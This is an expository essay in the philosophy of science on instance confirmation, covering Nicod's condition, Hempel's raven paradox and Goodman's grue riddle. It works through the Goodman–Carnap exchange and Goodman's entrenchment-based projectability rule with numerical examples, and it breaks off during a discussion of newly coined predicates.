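# Projectability and instance confirmation: Goodman's new riddle and the weak projectability rule

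## Instance confirmation and the raven paradox

Instance confirmation is the idea that observed cases of a general claim support that claim. Someone who finds a black raven has a reason, perhaps a slight one, to believe that all ravens are black. The idea belongs to confirmation theory, the branch of the philosophy of science that studies how evidence bears on hypotheses it cannot prove. The underlying question is when an observed case supports a claim about unobserved cases.

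Two problems emerged in the middle of the twentieth century for the simplest view of instance confirmation, that positive cases always support a generalisation. The philosopher Carl Hempel found that this view seems to make a green apple evidence that all ravens are black. Nelson Goodman then used the predicate "grue" (true of things examined before some time t if they are green, and of other things if they are blue) to argue that positive cases support a generalisation only when its predicates are of the right sort. He called these predicates projectable (in his spelling, "projectible"), meaning that their observed cases give reason to expect more of the same. Later writers expressed projectability as an inequality between probabilities. Weak projectability is the rule that finding one thing to have a property never makes it less likely that another thing has it. To judge whether this rule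 should replace instance confirmation, we first need to state instance confirmation exactly.

### Nicod's condition

The standard statement of instance confirmation goes back to Jean Nicod, a French philosopher who wrote on induction in the early 1920s. Nicod asked how a single fact could affect the probability of a law of the form "A entails B". He answered that a fact is favourable if it "consists of the presence of B in a case of A", and unfavourable if B is absent in a case of A. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, called this Nicod's criterion, though he did not mean to credit Nicod with inventing it. He thought it was perhaps the most common tacit understanding of confirmation.

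The favourable half is now called Nicod's condition, which says that observing an object that is both F and G confirms the generalisation H, "all F are G". Logicians read H as "nothing is F without being G", so H is true when there are no F. In Hempel's example, "all mermaids are green" is true because there are no mermaids.

Stating the condition in terms of probabilities requires two more notions. The conditional probability pr(A given B) is the probability of A supposing that B holds, and it equals pr(A and B) divided by pr(B). Background knowledge, written D, is whatever the observer already knows before the new observation. An example adapted from Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, uses both. A drawer holds three coins, one with heads on both sides, one with tails on both sides, and one ordinary. Someone draws a coin blind and tosses it, and it lands heads. Before the toss, the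 probability of having drawn the two-headed coin was 1/3. The probability of heads was 1/2, and the probability of "two-headed, and lands heads" was 1/3, so the probability of two-headed given heads is 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3.

Suppose the person knew beforehand that both sides of the coin were the same. The toss then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 1. If the person knew instead that the coin was ordinary, the probability starts at 0 and stays there. The toss is the same in all three cases, but its effect on the hypothesis depends on D.

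With this notation Afshar and Sunehag (2013), in *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox*, write Nicod's condition as

pr(H given Fa, Ga, D) > pr(H given D)

where Fa means that the object a is F, Ga means that it is G, and D leaves open both whether a is F and G and whether H is true. Learning that a is a black raven must leave "all ravens are black" more probable than it was before.

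A close relative of this inequality is easy to mistake for it. Suppose the observer already knows that a is a raven and only then checks its colour. Since H and Fa together imply Ga, the definition of conditional probability gives

pr(H given Ga, Fa, D) = pr(H given Fa, D) / pr(Ga given Fa, D)

and dividing by a number below 1 makes things bigger. If H stood at 0.3 and the raven had a 0.8 chance of being black, H moves up to 0.375. This holds for any probabilities at all, as long as H was possible and the colour was uncertain. Nicod's condition starts the comparison one step earlier, before the observer knew that a was a raven, and that first step can itself move H. Learning that there is a raven, for one thing, rules out the possibility that H is true by default. Maher suspects that Nicod's condition owes some of its appeal to people running the two statements together.

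### Two senses of "confirms"

So far, confirming a hypothesis has meant raising its probability. Philosophers have also used "confirm" to mean making a hypothesis probable, so that its probability given the evidence is above some threshold of at least one half. Discussions of the raven paradox went wrong for years because people confused the two senses.

The same evidence can confirm opposite hypotheses in the two senses. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is positive for 99 per cent of the ill and 1 per cent of the healthy. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.01 per cent to just under 1 per cent, so it confirms in the first sense that the patient has the disease. In the second sense it confirms that the patient is healthy, since that is still about 99 per cent probable, even though the result has made it less so.

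Nicod's condition could be true only in the first sense of "confirms". One black raven cannot make it probable that all ravens are black, as Hájek and Joyce point out in *Confirmation*, but it could plausibly raise the probability slightly. From here on, "confirms" means "raises the probability of, given the stated background knowledge".

Hempel wrote before it was standard to distinguish confirmation as high probability from confirmation as a rise in probability, and Maher finds both senses in his essay. Hempel held that an object which is F and G confirms "all F are G", which makes sense only if confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability. He also held that the hypotheses a piece of evidence confirms must be consistent with one another, and that evidence which confirms a hypothesis confirms all its logical consequences. Those two principles fit the high-probability sense but fail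 for a rise in probability. For example, before a fair coin is tossed twice, "heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each have probability 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, each rises to 1/2, so one result confirms two incompatible hypotheses. The principle about consequences fails too, which matters for the relation between generalisations and predictions.

### The raven paradox

Hempel began from the observation that one hypothesis can have several wordings. "All ravens are black" and "whatever is not black is not a raven" exclude exactly the same thing, a raven that is not black, and so they are logically equivalent. He then took Nicod's original criterion at face value, including a clause he added himself, that an object which does not satisfy the "if" part of a hypothesis is neutral towards it. The verdicts for the four possible kinds of object come out like this:

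| Object | "All ravens are black" | "Whatever is not black is not a raven" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | confirms | neutral |
| Raven that is not black | disconfirms | disconfirms |
| Black thing that is not a raven | neutral | neutral |
| Thing that is neither | neutral | confirms |

A black raven supports the hypothesis when it is worded "All ravens are black" but has no bearing on it when it is worded "All non-black things are non-ravens." A third equivalent wording, "Anything that is a raven and not black is both a raven and not a raven," can have no positive cases, because nothing can be both a raven and not a raven.

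Hempel concluded that on any adequate account of confirmation, whatever confirms one of two equivalent sentences must also confirm the other. He called this the equivalence condition. His main reason was that scientists use hypotheses as premises when they explain and predict, and a premise in a deduction can be replaced by an equivalent one. Without the condition, whether a prediction was sound could depend on which of two equivalent wordings of a hypothesis a scientist derived it from.

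The equivalence condition rules out Nicod's criterion as a necessary condition for confirmation, since black ravens must now support both wordings of the hypothesis. Hempel kept the criterion as a sufficient condition, so an object that is both F and G still confirms "all F are G". The paradox then follows in three steps.

1. A green apple is not black and not a raven. By Nicod's condition it confirms "whatever is not black is not a raven".
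2. That sentence is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. By the equivalence condition, the green apple confirms "all ravens are black".

(The apple comes from later writers. Hempel's own examples were a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow.) The argument also works in terms of probability. Nicod's condition holds for any F and G, so it holds when F is "not black" and G is "not a raven". Seeing the apple therefore raises pr(nothing non-black is a raven). Equivalent sentences have equal probability, so pr(all ravens are black) rises by the same amount.

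Hempel extended the paradox by rewording "All ravens are black" as the equivalent "Anything that either is or is not a raven is either not a raven or black." Every object either is or is not a raven, so any object that is not a raven confirms the hypothesis, whatever its colour, and so does any black object, whatever its kind. Goodman joked that this would let people do ornithology indoors.

### Ways out

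Nicod's condition, the equivalence condition and the belief that apples are irrelevant to the colour of ravens cannot all be right. Every response to the paradox rejects one of them.

Some writers reject Nicod's condition. Background knowledge can cause problems for it, as in a case due to Rosenkrantz that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*. The hypothesis is that each of three people in a room leaves with somebody else's hat. If the first leaves with the second's hat and the second with the first's, these are two positive cases, but together they refute the hypothesis because the third can now only leave with his own hat. Hempel would presumably have replied that this hypothesis relates pairs of things, and he had confined the condition to hypotheses about one thing at a time. W. V. Quine objected on other grounds. He thought that only predicates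 for natural kinds, whose instances really resemble one another, take part in confirmation. "Raven" and "black" plausibly qualify, but "non-raven" applies to things as different as electrons and quasars.

Hájek and Joyce note that one can also read Quine as attacking the equivalence condition. On this reading, "all ravens are black" is fit for confirmation, but its rewording in terms of non-black things is not. Other writers have denied that the two sentences are equivalent, and Hempel examined two versions of this proposal. In the first, "all ravens are black" is taken to imply that there are ravens, and the other sentence that there are non-black things. The two then differ in content, and the apple can support the sentence about non-black things without supporting the one about ravens. In the second version, each hypothesis has a field of application, such as the class of ravens, and only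 objects from that field count as evidence. Hempel rejected both versions, mostly because scientists do not use hypotheses that way. A law about extreme astrophysical conditions need not imply that such conditions ever occur. And a chemist may use "all sodium salts burn yellow" to test a substance that turns out to contain no sodium salt, which puts it outside the field.

Hempel accepted the conclusion and considered the air of paradox a psychological illusion, which he explained with a flame test. Suppose someone holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, the flame does not turn yellow, and the person offers this as support for "all sodium salts burn yellow". This seems silly. But if a substance of unknown composition fails to turn the flame yellow, and a later analysis finds no sodium salt in it, the result does seem to support the hypothesis, since it is what the hypothesis would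 lead one to expect. Hempel argued that the only difference is that everybody already knows ice contains no sodium salt, so the first test could not have gone against the hypothesis. Likewise, the apple supports the hypothesis about ravens if one judges it without using what one already knows about apples. Hempel credited the basic idea of this argument to Goodman. Many later writers who use probabilities also accept the conclusion, but add that the apple's support is tiny compared with a black raven's.

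### All cases and the next case

The paradox concerns a claim about all ravens, but people usually want something more modest from induction, such as a prediction of the next raven's colour from those seen so far. Afshar and Sunehag distinguish Nicod's condition, a rule about generalisations, from projectability, a rule about a single prediction from one individual to another. Rudolf Carnap, whose work shaped the probabilistic study of confirmation, thought inference from sample to sample more important than inference to laws.

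Evidence can support the prediction that the next raven is black without supporting the generalisation that all ravens are black, even though the generalisation implies the prediction. A single white raven refutes the generalisation, and no number of black ravens can change that, but observing a hundred more black ones still gives good reason to expect the next to be black.

Hempel's principle about consequences breaks down in the opposite case, where evidence supports a generalization but counts against one of its instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* has an example about companies in one sector of the economy. If you learn that one of them increased its revenue last year, this gives some support to "all companies in this sector increased their revenue", because the whole sector may have grown. But it may also count against the claim that a particular competitor's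 revenue increased, because the company may have taken customers from that competitor.

Numbers make it plain that both can happen at once. Let the sector contain just two companies, a and b, and let the probabilities be these:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both grew | 0.1 |
| Only a grew | 0.4 |
| Only b grew | 0.4 |
| Neither grew | 0.1 |

Initially, the probability that both grew is 0.1, and the probability that b grew is 0.5. Learning that a grew leaves only the first two rows, whose probabilities total 0.5, so the probability that both grew doubles to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The probability that b grew is now also 0.2, down from 0.5, because "both grew" and "b grew" are equivalent once a's growth is certain. So learning that a grew confirms the generalisation but disconfirms the prediction about the only other case it covers. This agrees with Nicod's condition but violates weak projectability.

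## Goodman's new riddle of induction

In the example of the two companies, Goodman would not have said that the growth of one confirms that both grew, because he held that an instance confirms a generalisation only if it gives some reason to believe the other instances. He first raised the problem in a three-page note, *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), and gave it its best-known form in the third chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

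### Defining valid induction

The chapter begins with the old problem of induction. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that predictions do not follow logically from past experience. Bread has always nourished people, but it is conceivable that the next loaf will not. Hume attributed such predictions to habit, and critics objected that he had explained why people make predictions but not what makes some of them right. Goodman thought the critics wanted a guarantee that nobody could give, and he argued this by comparing induction with deduction.

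People justify a deductive argument by showing that it obeys the rules of logic. Goodman thought the rules, in turn, are justified by their agreement with the particular deductions people accept. When a rule allows a deduction that people cannot accept, they change the rule, and when a deduction breaks a rule they are unwilling to change, they give up the deduction. For example, logicians once allowed the step from "all mermaids are green" to "some mermaids are green", but dropped the rule when they wanted to reason about things that might not exist. Goodman admitted that this is circular, since the rules and the accepted deductions support each other, but he thought neither could be justified in any other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, John Rawls later coined the term "reflective equilibrium" for this procedure.

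Goodman treated induction in the same way. To justify a prediction is to show that it obeys rules that fit the predictions people accept on reflection. The remaining task is to state those rules, which amounts to defining valid induction. Carvalho (2018), in *Goodman e o projeto de uma definição construtiva de "indução válida"*, stresses that the definition has to pick out the inductions people accept as good, however their minds arrive at them, so the problem is not handed over to psychologists. Carvalho also thinks this approach has a drawback, because a prediction could be justified in Goodman's sense even if our whole practice of prediction were unreliable. Goodman therefore gives no answer to someone who doubts induction altogether. But the new riddle does not depend on such doubts. Goodman took it for granted that the emeralds people have yet to examine are green, and he complained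 that the available definitions of induction could not explain why this is the right prediction.

### Support that passes to other cases

Goodman had in mind Hempel's definition of confirmation, which built on Nicod's condition. Hempel wanted to judge whether evidence supports a hypothesis from the logical form of the sentences alone, as a logician can judge whether a deduction is valid without knowing what its nouns refer to.

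Goodman thought this theory could handle the ravens. If people know only that an object is neither black nor a raven, then by Hempel's definition it supports "all ravens are black", but it equally supports "no ravens are black" and "there are no ravens". As in Hempel's flame test, the result seems absurd only because people bring in what they already know. If they state that knowledge as evidence, the definition accounts for it properly. For example, one black raven refutes "no ravens are black" but not "all ravens are black".

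Another kind of support worried him more. Goodman joined three unrelated claims into one: 8497 is a prime number, the far side of the moon is flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Tuesday. Establishing any one of them would support the whole, because less would then remain in doubt. Suppose each claim has probability 1/2 and they are independent. The conjunction has probability 1/8, and settling one claim in its favour raises this to 1/4. The other two claims stay at 1/2. (As it happens, all three are false. 8497 is 29 times 293.)

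Goodman refused to call this confirmation. For him, an instance confirms a hypothesis only if it gives the hypothesis some credibility that passes on to other instances. This is stricter than the sense defined earlier, in which evidence confirms whatever it makes more probable. Establishing one part of a conjunction confirms the conjunction in the earlier sense but not in Goodman's.

The same difference separates two generalisations that have exactly the same form:

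- All pieces of copper conduct electricity.
- All men in this room are third sons.

Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives a reason to think that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that the others are. If there are five men in the room and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being a third son, the probability that all five are is 1 in 100,000. Finding that the first man is a third son raises this to 1 in 10,000, but each of the other four still has a 1 in 10 chance. So the instance raises the probability of the generalisation, as Nicod's condition requires, without raising the probability that any other man is a third son.

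Someone might think it equally likely that all copper conducts and that each piece independently has a 1/2 chance of conducting. Before any test, the probability that a given piece conducts is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the probability that two given pieces both conduct is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. After one piece has conducted, the probability that the next one will is 5/8 divided by 3/4, or 5/6. Here the support does pass from one piece to another, because the first result counts against the 1/2-chance hypothesis, which is about every piece of copper.

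Goodman called generalisations like the one about copper lawlike and those like the one about third sons accidental. Lawlike generalisations also support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the pen on the desk were copper, it would conduct electricity, but nobody thinks that a passer-by entering the room would be a third son. Here "lawlike" means little more than "able to gain credibility from its instances", so the label does not yet explain the difference. Goodman wanted to know what makes a generalisation lawlike, and the two examples show that it cannot be logical form.

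One might think that the trouble is confined to odd cases about rooms. Goodman's next example involves no room.

### Green and grue emeralds

Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time t was green. Each is a positive instance of "all emeralds are green", so it supports that hypothesis by Hempel's definition. A thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. The examined emeralds are therefore also positive instances of "all emeralds are grue", and by Hempel's definition they support that hypothesis equally.

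The two hypotheses disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t. A stone that a miner digs up next year will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. The grue hypothesis would be true, without any stone changing colour, if people happened to examine only green emeralds before t and all the rest had been blue since they formed.

Everyone knows which prediction to make. So a definition that supports both equally is wrong, and the rule that positive instances support a generalisation has to be restricted somehow. In Goodman's sense of "confirm", the green stones confirm "all emeralds are green" because they lend credibility to the claim that other emeralds are green. They lend none to the claim that emeralds examined later are grue, that is, blue. (Whether they nonetheless raise the probability of "all emeralds are grue" is a separate question, which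 depends on the probabilities one starts with.)

A footnote makes the problem worse. Let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been a green emerald, and therefore grue. These observations of emeralds support "all emeroses are grue", which implies that roses examined after t will be blue. "All emeralds are grue" has an odd predicate only at the end, but "all emeroses are grue" also has one at the beginning, and Goodman thought these were just as hard to deal with.

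The recipe works for any prediction about things that nobody has examined yet. To predict that swans examined after t will be made of glass, let F mean "is an emerald examined before t or a swan examined later", and let G mean "is examined before t and green, or is not examined before t and is made of glass". Every F examined so far has been G. So if we may extend any past regularity to new cases, we may predict anything. Goodman wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He thought that Hume, who traced predictions to regularities in experience, had failed to notice that only some regularities produce habits of expectation.

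### Can other evidence settle it?

Goodman considered the suggestion that the riddle is the raven paradox again, with people relying on knowledge they have not stated, such as that samples of one material usually agree in whether they conduct electricity, and that men in a room usually differ in how many older brothers they have. He agreed that people use such knowledge, but pointed out that stating it does not help here as it did with the ravens, because under Hempel's definition, facts about iron or about the men in another room have no bearing on the hypotheses about copper or about this room. Adding that the grass and limes people have examined so far were green does not help either, because they were all grue too.

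Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, argues against Goodman that the riddle threatens Hempel's theory no more than the raven paradox does. By Hempel's definition, any object that is not a raven supports "all ravens are black". Likewise, any object that is not an emerald examined after t supports "all emeralds examined after t are blue". An emerald examined last year is such an object, so it supports the prediction of blue emeralds in the way that an apple supports the raven hypothesis, even without the word "grue". Goodman's own test would reject the support in this case too, since last year's emerald gives no credibility to the claim that a particular later one is blue. If Boyce is right, though, Hempel could not consistently accept the raven paradox as harmless and treat grue as fatal to his theory. Hempel did concede that nobody can define confirmation by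 logical form alone.

Goodman found it more promising to suppose that other evidence works indirectly. Observations of other materials support the hypotheses that all iron conducts electricity and that no rubber does, and these might in turn make the hypothesis about copper lawlike. Observations of other rooms, where the men differ, would show that the hypothesis about third sons is not lawlike. But Goodman asked which hypotheses can help each other in this way. Evidence that all iron conducts electricity supports "all zirconium conducts electricity" but not "everything on my desk conducts electricity". The natural explanation is that iron and zirconium both fall under a broader hypothesis, that things made of the same material agree in whether they conduct. But iron and the things on the desk also fall under a broader hypothesis, that any things that are either all of one material or all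 on one desk agree in whether they conduct. To explain why only the first of these broader hypotheses matters, one has to call it lawlike and the second accidental, which is the distinction that needed explaining.

### The marbles and the exchange with Carnap

Goodman had made the basic point nine years earlier in *A Query on Confirmation*. In his example, someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to VE day (8 May 1945, when the war in Europe ended), and every marble is red. The predicate S applies to marbles drawn up to that day if they are red, and to later ones if they are some other colour. All ninety-nine marbles are S, but if the next one is also S, it will not be red.

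Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n observed cases are positive, the next is positive with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ninety-nine red marbles, the next is red with probability 100/101. But the same ninety-nine marbles are also S, so the next is S, and therefore not red, with probability 100/101. These two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to almost 2, so applying the rule to both predicates leads to a contradiction.

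The problem does not depend on a date. Goodman also let S mean "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100", where the number serves only as the marble's name. The theories he was criticising required basic predicates to be logically independent, but this does not solve the problem. The requirement keeps "red" and S out of the same language, but a language with S and without "red" also meets it, and in that language the ninety-nine marbles support the prediction that the next will not be red.

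His other example in the note, which came from Hempel, concerns how the evidence is divided. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, an observer considers the prediction that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If the observer records each toss separately, two thirds have been non-red, and the theory of Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 per cent. If the observer counts groups of three, all thirty-two groups have had the pattern, and the degree of confirmation is 1.

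The second figure takes more of the evidence into account, namely the order of the tosses, but Goodman argued that this is not enough to make it better. He imagined ninety-six tosses with no pattern at all. Someone who treated the whole series as a single case could predict that the next ninety-six would repeat it exactly, and the theory would give this prediction a degree of confirmation of 1. An observer who recorded everything would also have to include the date of each toss, and then nothing could ever be repeated. People project some patterns and ignore others, and Goodman knew of nobody who had stated how they choose.

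Rudolf Carnap, whose theory was among those Goodman criticised, answered in 1947. Goodman responded the same year, and Carnap replied again in 1948. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, follows the exchange and quotes Carnap's main proposal. Carnap thought that writers such as Laplace had always intended their rules to apply to "purely qualitative properties only" and had not bothered to say so. A purely qualitative property, such as "blue or not warm", can be expressed without naming any particular thing, place or time. Being identical with a particular marble is a purely positional property, and S is partly qualitative and partly positional. Carnap tentatively suggested that all purely qualitative properties are projectable, that purely positional ones are not, and that mixed ones needed more study.

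This proposal depends on a stock of basic properties from which to build the others. MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, argues that Carnap was relying on metaphysics here, despite his famous opposition to it. On this reading, "green" is projectable and "grue" is not because only "green" corresponds to a simple property. In his 1947 response, Goodman doubted that any property is simple in itself. It seemed to him that whether a property can be analysed into simpler ones depends on the system of analysis, much as whether a body is moving depends on the frame of reference.

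In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman considered ways to make the proposal precise. Banning generalisations that mention a particular thing or place does not exclude "all emeralds are grue", which mentions none. Nor does it exclude generalisations about the men in a particular room, since we can coin a word that applies to exactly those men. Banning every generalisation that has an equivalent mentioning a place would exclude all generalisations, because even "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

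That leaves the predicates. Surely "grue" is suspect because its definition mentions a time, and "green" has no such definition? Goodman's answer uses a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. The four possible cases are these:

| First examined | Colour | In the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Before t | Green | Grue |
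| Before t | Blue | Bleen |
| Later or never | Green | Bleen |
| Later or never | Blue | Grue |

A speaker of English defines "grue" as "examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue". Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would instead define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". For that person, "green" is the word whose definition refers to a time. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so whether a predicate counts as positional depends on which words one starts with.

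The symmetry defeats any test based on whether a predicate's definition mentions times or places. It also explains why a theory like Hempel's, which was based only on the form of sentences, could not separate the two hypotheses. But it does not show that green and grue are alike in every way, and Goodman never claimed they were. Nor does it refute the view MacBride finds in Carnap, which is about properties, not the words for them. Two predicates can be definable from each other even though only one of them corresponds to a real resemblance between things. Carnap lacked a way to tell which predicate that is without already knowing which one to project. Goodman wrote that he could not tell whether a predicate was qualitative except by asking whether generalisations that use it are lawlike, which would beg the question.

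Carnap eventually accepted part of this. Groves quotes a late paper in which Carnap says that any principle of induction that works for blue and green needs a condition to keep it from applying to grue, and that nobody can show such a condition is adequate without considering what the predicates mean. Richard Jeffrey, who worked closely with Carnap, thought the lasting effect of Goodman's note was the lesson that anyone who assigns probabilities to sentences must attend to what their words mean. Jeffrey found that unsurprising and even healthy, but he saw that Goodman, who distrusted talk of meanings, would think it fatal.

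Groves defends Carnap by arguing that a system of inductive logic can express the assumption that green is projectable and grue is not, even though it cannot show that the assumption is justified. The system expresses it by applying its principle to green but not to grue. Carnap never tried to justify the assumption, and Groves thinks nobody else has succeeded. This seems a fair defence of Carnap, but it does not answer Goodman's question, because the user of the system still has to know which predicates the principle should apply to.

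Such a list would also have to vary with the circumstances, because whether a predicate is projectable depends partly on the things it is applied to. Following a remark by John Earman, Groves argues that even ordinary predicates can fail to be projectable. Somebody who eats a blackcurrant sweet from a tube with a fixed mixture of flavours has reason to think the next is less likely to be blackcurrant. Even "green" fails in a pack of cards. If 8 of the 32 cards are green, the chance of drawing a green card is 25 per cent, but once one green card has been removed, the chance that the next is green drops to 7 in 31, or about 23 per cent. Goodman instead proposed to judge predicates by entrenchment, a measure of how often people have actually projected them in the past.

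## Goodman's own rule: projection by entrenched predicates

Hempel had tried to define confirmation using only the evidence and the form of the hypothesis. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman proposed a procedure for sorting hypotheses that also uses the record of what people have predicted in the past. He thought this was legitimate because people already have some knowledge when they take up the problem of induction, and a definition of valid induction may draw on it.

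### Actual projections and entrenchment

A person actually projects a hypothesis by adopting it after examining some but not all of its cases. The hypothesis need not be true or even sensible. A European in 1600 who had seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white had projected that hypothesis, even though it is false. Someone who could have drawn the conclusion but never did had not projected it.

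Goodman used three more terms to describe the status of a hypothesis at a given time. It is supported if at least one examined case is positive, violated if at least one is negative, and exhausted if there are no cases left to examine. "All swans are white" was supported and unviolated in Europe until Dutch sailors found black swans in Australia in 1697. "All the coins on this table are silver" becomes exhausted once someone has examined every coin, and it then predicts nothing.

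Only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted are candidates for projection. Before t, the green and grue hypotheses about emeralds both meet these conditions. The two predicates differ because people adopted hypotheses about green things but never thought of the ones about grue things.

Goodman used that difference to define entrenchment. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have actually projected it, or have projected other predicates that are true of exactly the same things. Goodman wrote that "green" has the "more impressive biography". Failed projections count too, so Europeans who wrongly concluded that all swans are white still added to the entrenchment of "swan" and "white".

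Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, stresses that entrenchment belongs to classes of things, and only indirectly to words. When chemists introduced the term "H2O", it was immediately as well entrenched as "water" because it refers to the same stuff. A French speaker's predictions about what is *vert* likewise add to the entrenchment of "green". Otherwise, every translation or new synonym would start with no entrenchment.

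Entrenchment is therefore different from familiarity. An unfamiliar word can be well entrenched if it is true of the same things as a common one, and a familiar phrase can be poorly entrenched. Everybody understands "third son", but hardly anybody has made predictions about who will be one. Goodman admitted that the line between projecting a predicate and using it in some other way is inexact. Dorst suspects that little depends on this distinction, partly because Goodman himself later treated entrenchment as more or less the same as habitual use.

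### How one hypothesis overrides another

The 1955 edition had several rules for eliminating hypotheses. In 1970 Robert Schwartz, Israel Scheffler and Goodman replaced them with a single rule, which was included in later editions of the book. The rule compares only hypotheses of the form "all F are G" that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if one of its two predicates is much better entrenched than its counterpart and the other predicate is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart. A hypothesis overrides a rival if the two conflict, it is the better entrenched of the two, and it does not itself conflict with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. The rule then sorts the candidates into three groups:

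| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Projectable | Every candidate that conflicts with the hypothesis is overridden |
| Unprojectable | The hypothesis is itself overridden |
| Nonprojectable | The hypothesis conflicts with another, and neither is overridden |

Here is how the rule works for emeralds at some time before t.

1. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are supported, unviolated and unexhausted.
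2. The two hypotheses conflict, because one implies that an emerald examined after t will be green and the other that it will be blue.
3. Both begin with "emerald", so they are equally entrenched in that position.
4. People have projected "green" countless times and "grue" practically never, so the green hypothesis is the better entrenched.
5. No still better entrenched candidate conflicts with the green hypothesis. It therefore overrides the grue hypothesis, which is unprojectable.

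The green hypothesis is projectable only if its other rivals are ruled out too, including those that use versions of "grue" with different dates or colours. Goodman's rule excludes them for the same reason, since nobody has projected those predicates either.

Entrenchment matters as much for the first predicate in a hypothesis as for the second. Goodman's word "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Suppose, for simplicity, that every rose examined so far has been red. The green emeralds are positive cases of "all emeroses are green", which implies that roses examined after t will be green and so conflicts with "all roses are red". The colours are about equally entrenched, but "rose" is far better entrenched than "emerose", so the rule favours "all roses are red".

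The clause about still better entrenched hypotheses prevents an overridden hypothesis from overriding others. Suppose there are three hypotheses, listed from best to worst entrenched: "all emeralds are green", "all stones in the museum's east gallery are blue" and "all stones that Smith donated are red". The gallery contains an unexamined emerald and an unexamined stone that Smith donated. The emerald hypothesis overrides the gallery hypothesis. The gallery hypothesis therefore does not override the Smith hypothesis, although the two conflict and the gallery hypothesis is better entrenched. If Smith donated no emeralds, the Smith hypothesis is projectable.

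The third verdict, nonprojectable, applies when hypotheses conflict and neither overrides the other. Suppose that everyone who has taken a certain drug has recovered, that everyone with a certain mutation has died, and that a patient with the mutation is about to take the drug for the first time. "Everyone who takes the drug recovers" and "everyone with the mutation dies" conflict over this patient. If their predicates are equally entrenched, both hypotheses are nonprojectable until somebody sees what happens. That seems right for this patient but too strict for patients without the mutation. A doctor can still project a narrower hypothesis for them, "everyone without the mutation who takes the drug recovers", because it doesn't conflict with the mutation hypothesis.

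### Overhypotheses and the bags of marbles

So far, the rule determines only whether a hypothesis is projectable. But some projectable hypotheses deserve more confidence than others, and Goodman wanted to account for this too. He also had to explain which broader hypotheses allow evidence about one thing to support a claim about another, the problem he had left open about iron and copper.

Goodman's example is a stack of bags of marbles. Someone has drawn a few marbles from bag B, all red, and is considering the hypothesis "all the marbles in bag B are red". Other bags from the stack each held marbles of a single colour, one all blue, another all white. Those marbles are not red and are not positive cases of the hypothesis about bag B, but they make it more credible because they support "every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour". Someone who has emptied twenty such bags needs only one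 red marble from bag B to predict the colour of the rest. Goodman called the claim about the stack an overhypothesis of the claim about bag B.

Goodman defined overhypotheses using what he called parent predicates. One predicate is a parent of another if it applies to the class of exactly those things that the other is true of. "Uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things and to the class of blue things, so it is a parent of both "red" and "blue". "Bagful in the stack" applies to the contents of bag B, so it is a parent of "marble in bag B". A hypothesis is an overhypothesis of another if each of its two predicates is a parent of the corresponding predicate in the other.

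Goodman then required the overhypothesis to be projectable itself, and gave better-entrenched overhypotheses more influence. He invented the word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to one particular bagful of marbles. If every fleet inspected was painted a single colour, this supports "every bagleet is uniform in colour", which is formally an overhypothesis of the claim that all the marbles in that bag are red. But nobody has made predictions about bagleets, so the fleets lend practically no credibility to the claim about marbles. The same reasoning answers the question about copper and the things on a desk, because people have long made predictions about materials but never about classes that are either all of one material or all on one desk.

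A new predicate also gets some entrenchment from its parent predicates. Nobody had projected "marble in bag B" before someone filled the bag, but the predicate inherits some entrenchment from people's many earlier predictions about bagfuls of things. Goodman distinguished this inherited entrenchment from earned entrenchment, which comes from projections of the predicate itself or of other predicates true of the same things. He used inherited entrenchment only to decide between predicates with about equal earned entrenchment.

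### New words

Goodman meant his rule to leave room for new scientific terms, even though it favours predicates with a long record of projection. It eliminates particular hypotheses when they conflict with better entrenched ones, but does not ban unfamiliar predicates as such. When Marie and Pierre Curie introduced the word "radioactive" in 1898, nobody had projected it. But "all thorium is radioactive" did not contradict any established generalisation about thorium, so the predicate's novelty alone did not rule the hypothesis out.

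Rival predicates that are equally new pose a harder problem. Let "radinert" apply to things examined before t if they are radioactive and to other things if they are not. Every piece of thorium examined in 1898 was both radioactive and radinert. The two predicates conflict over later samples, and neither had been projected before. On earned entrenchment alone, "All thorium is radioactive" and "All thorium is radinert" therefore tie and both are nonprojectable, so the rule would have wrongly barred physicists from projecting the first.

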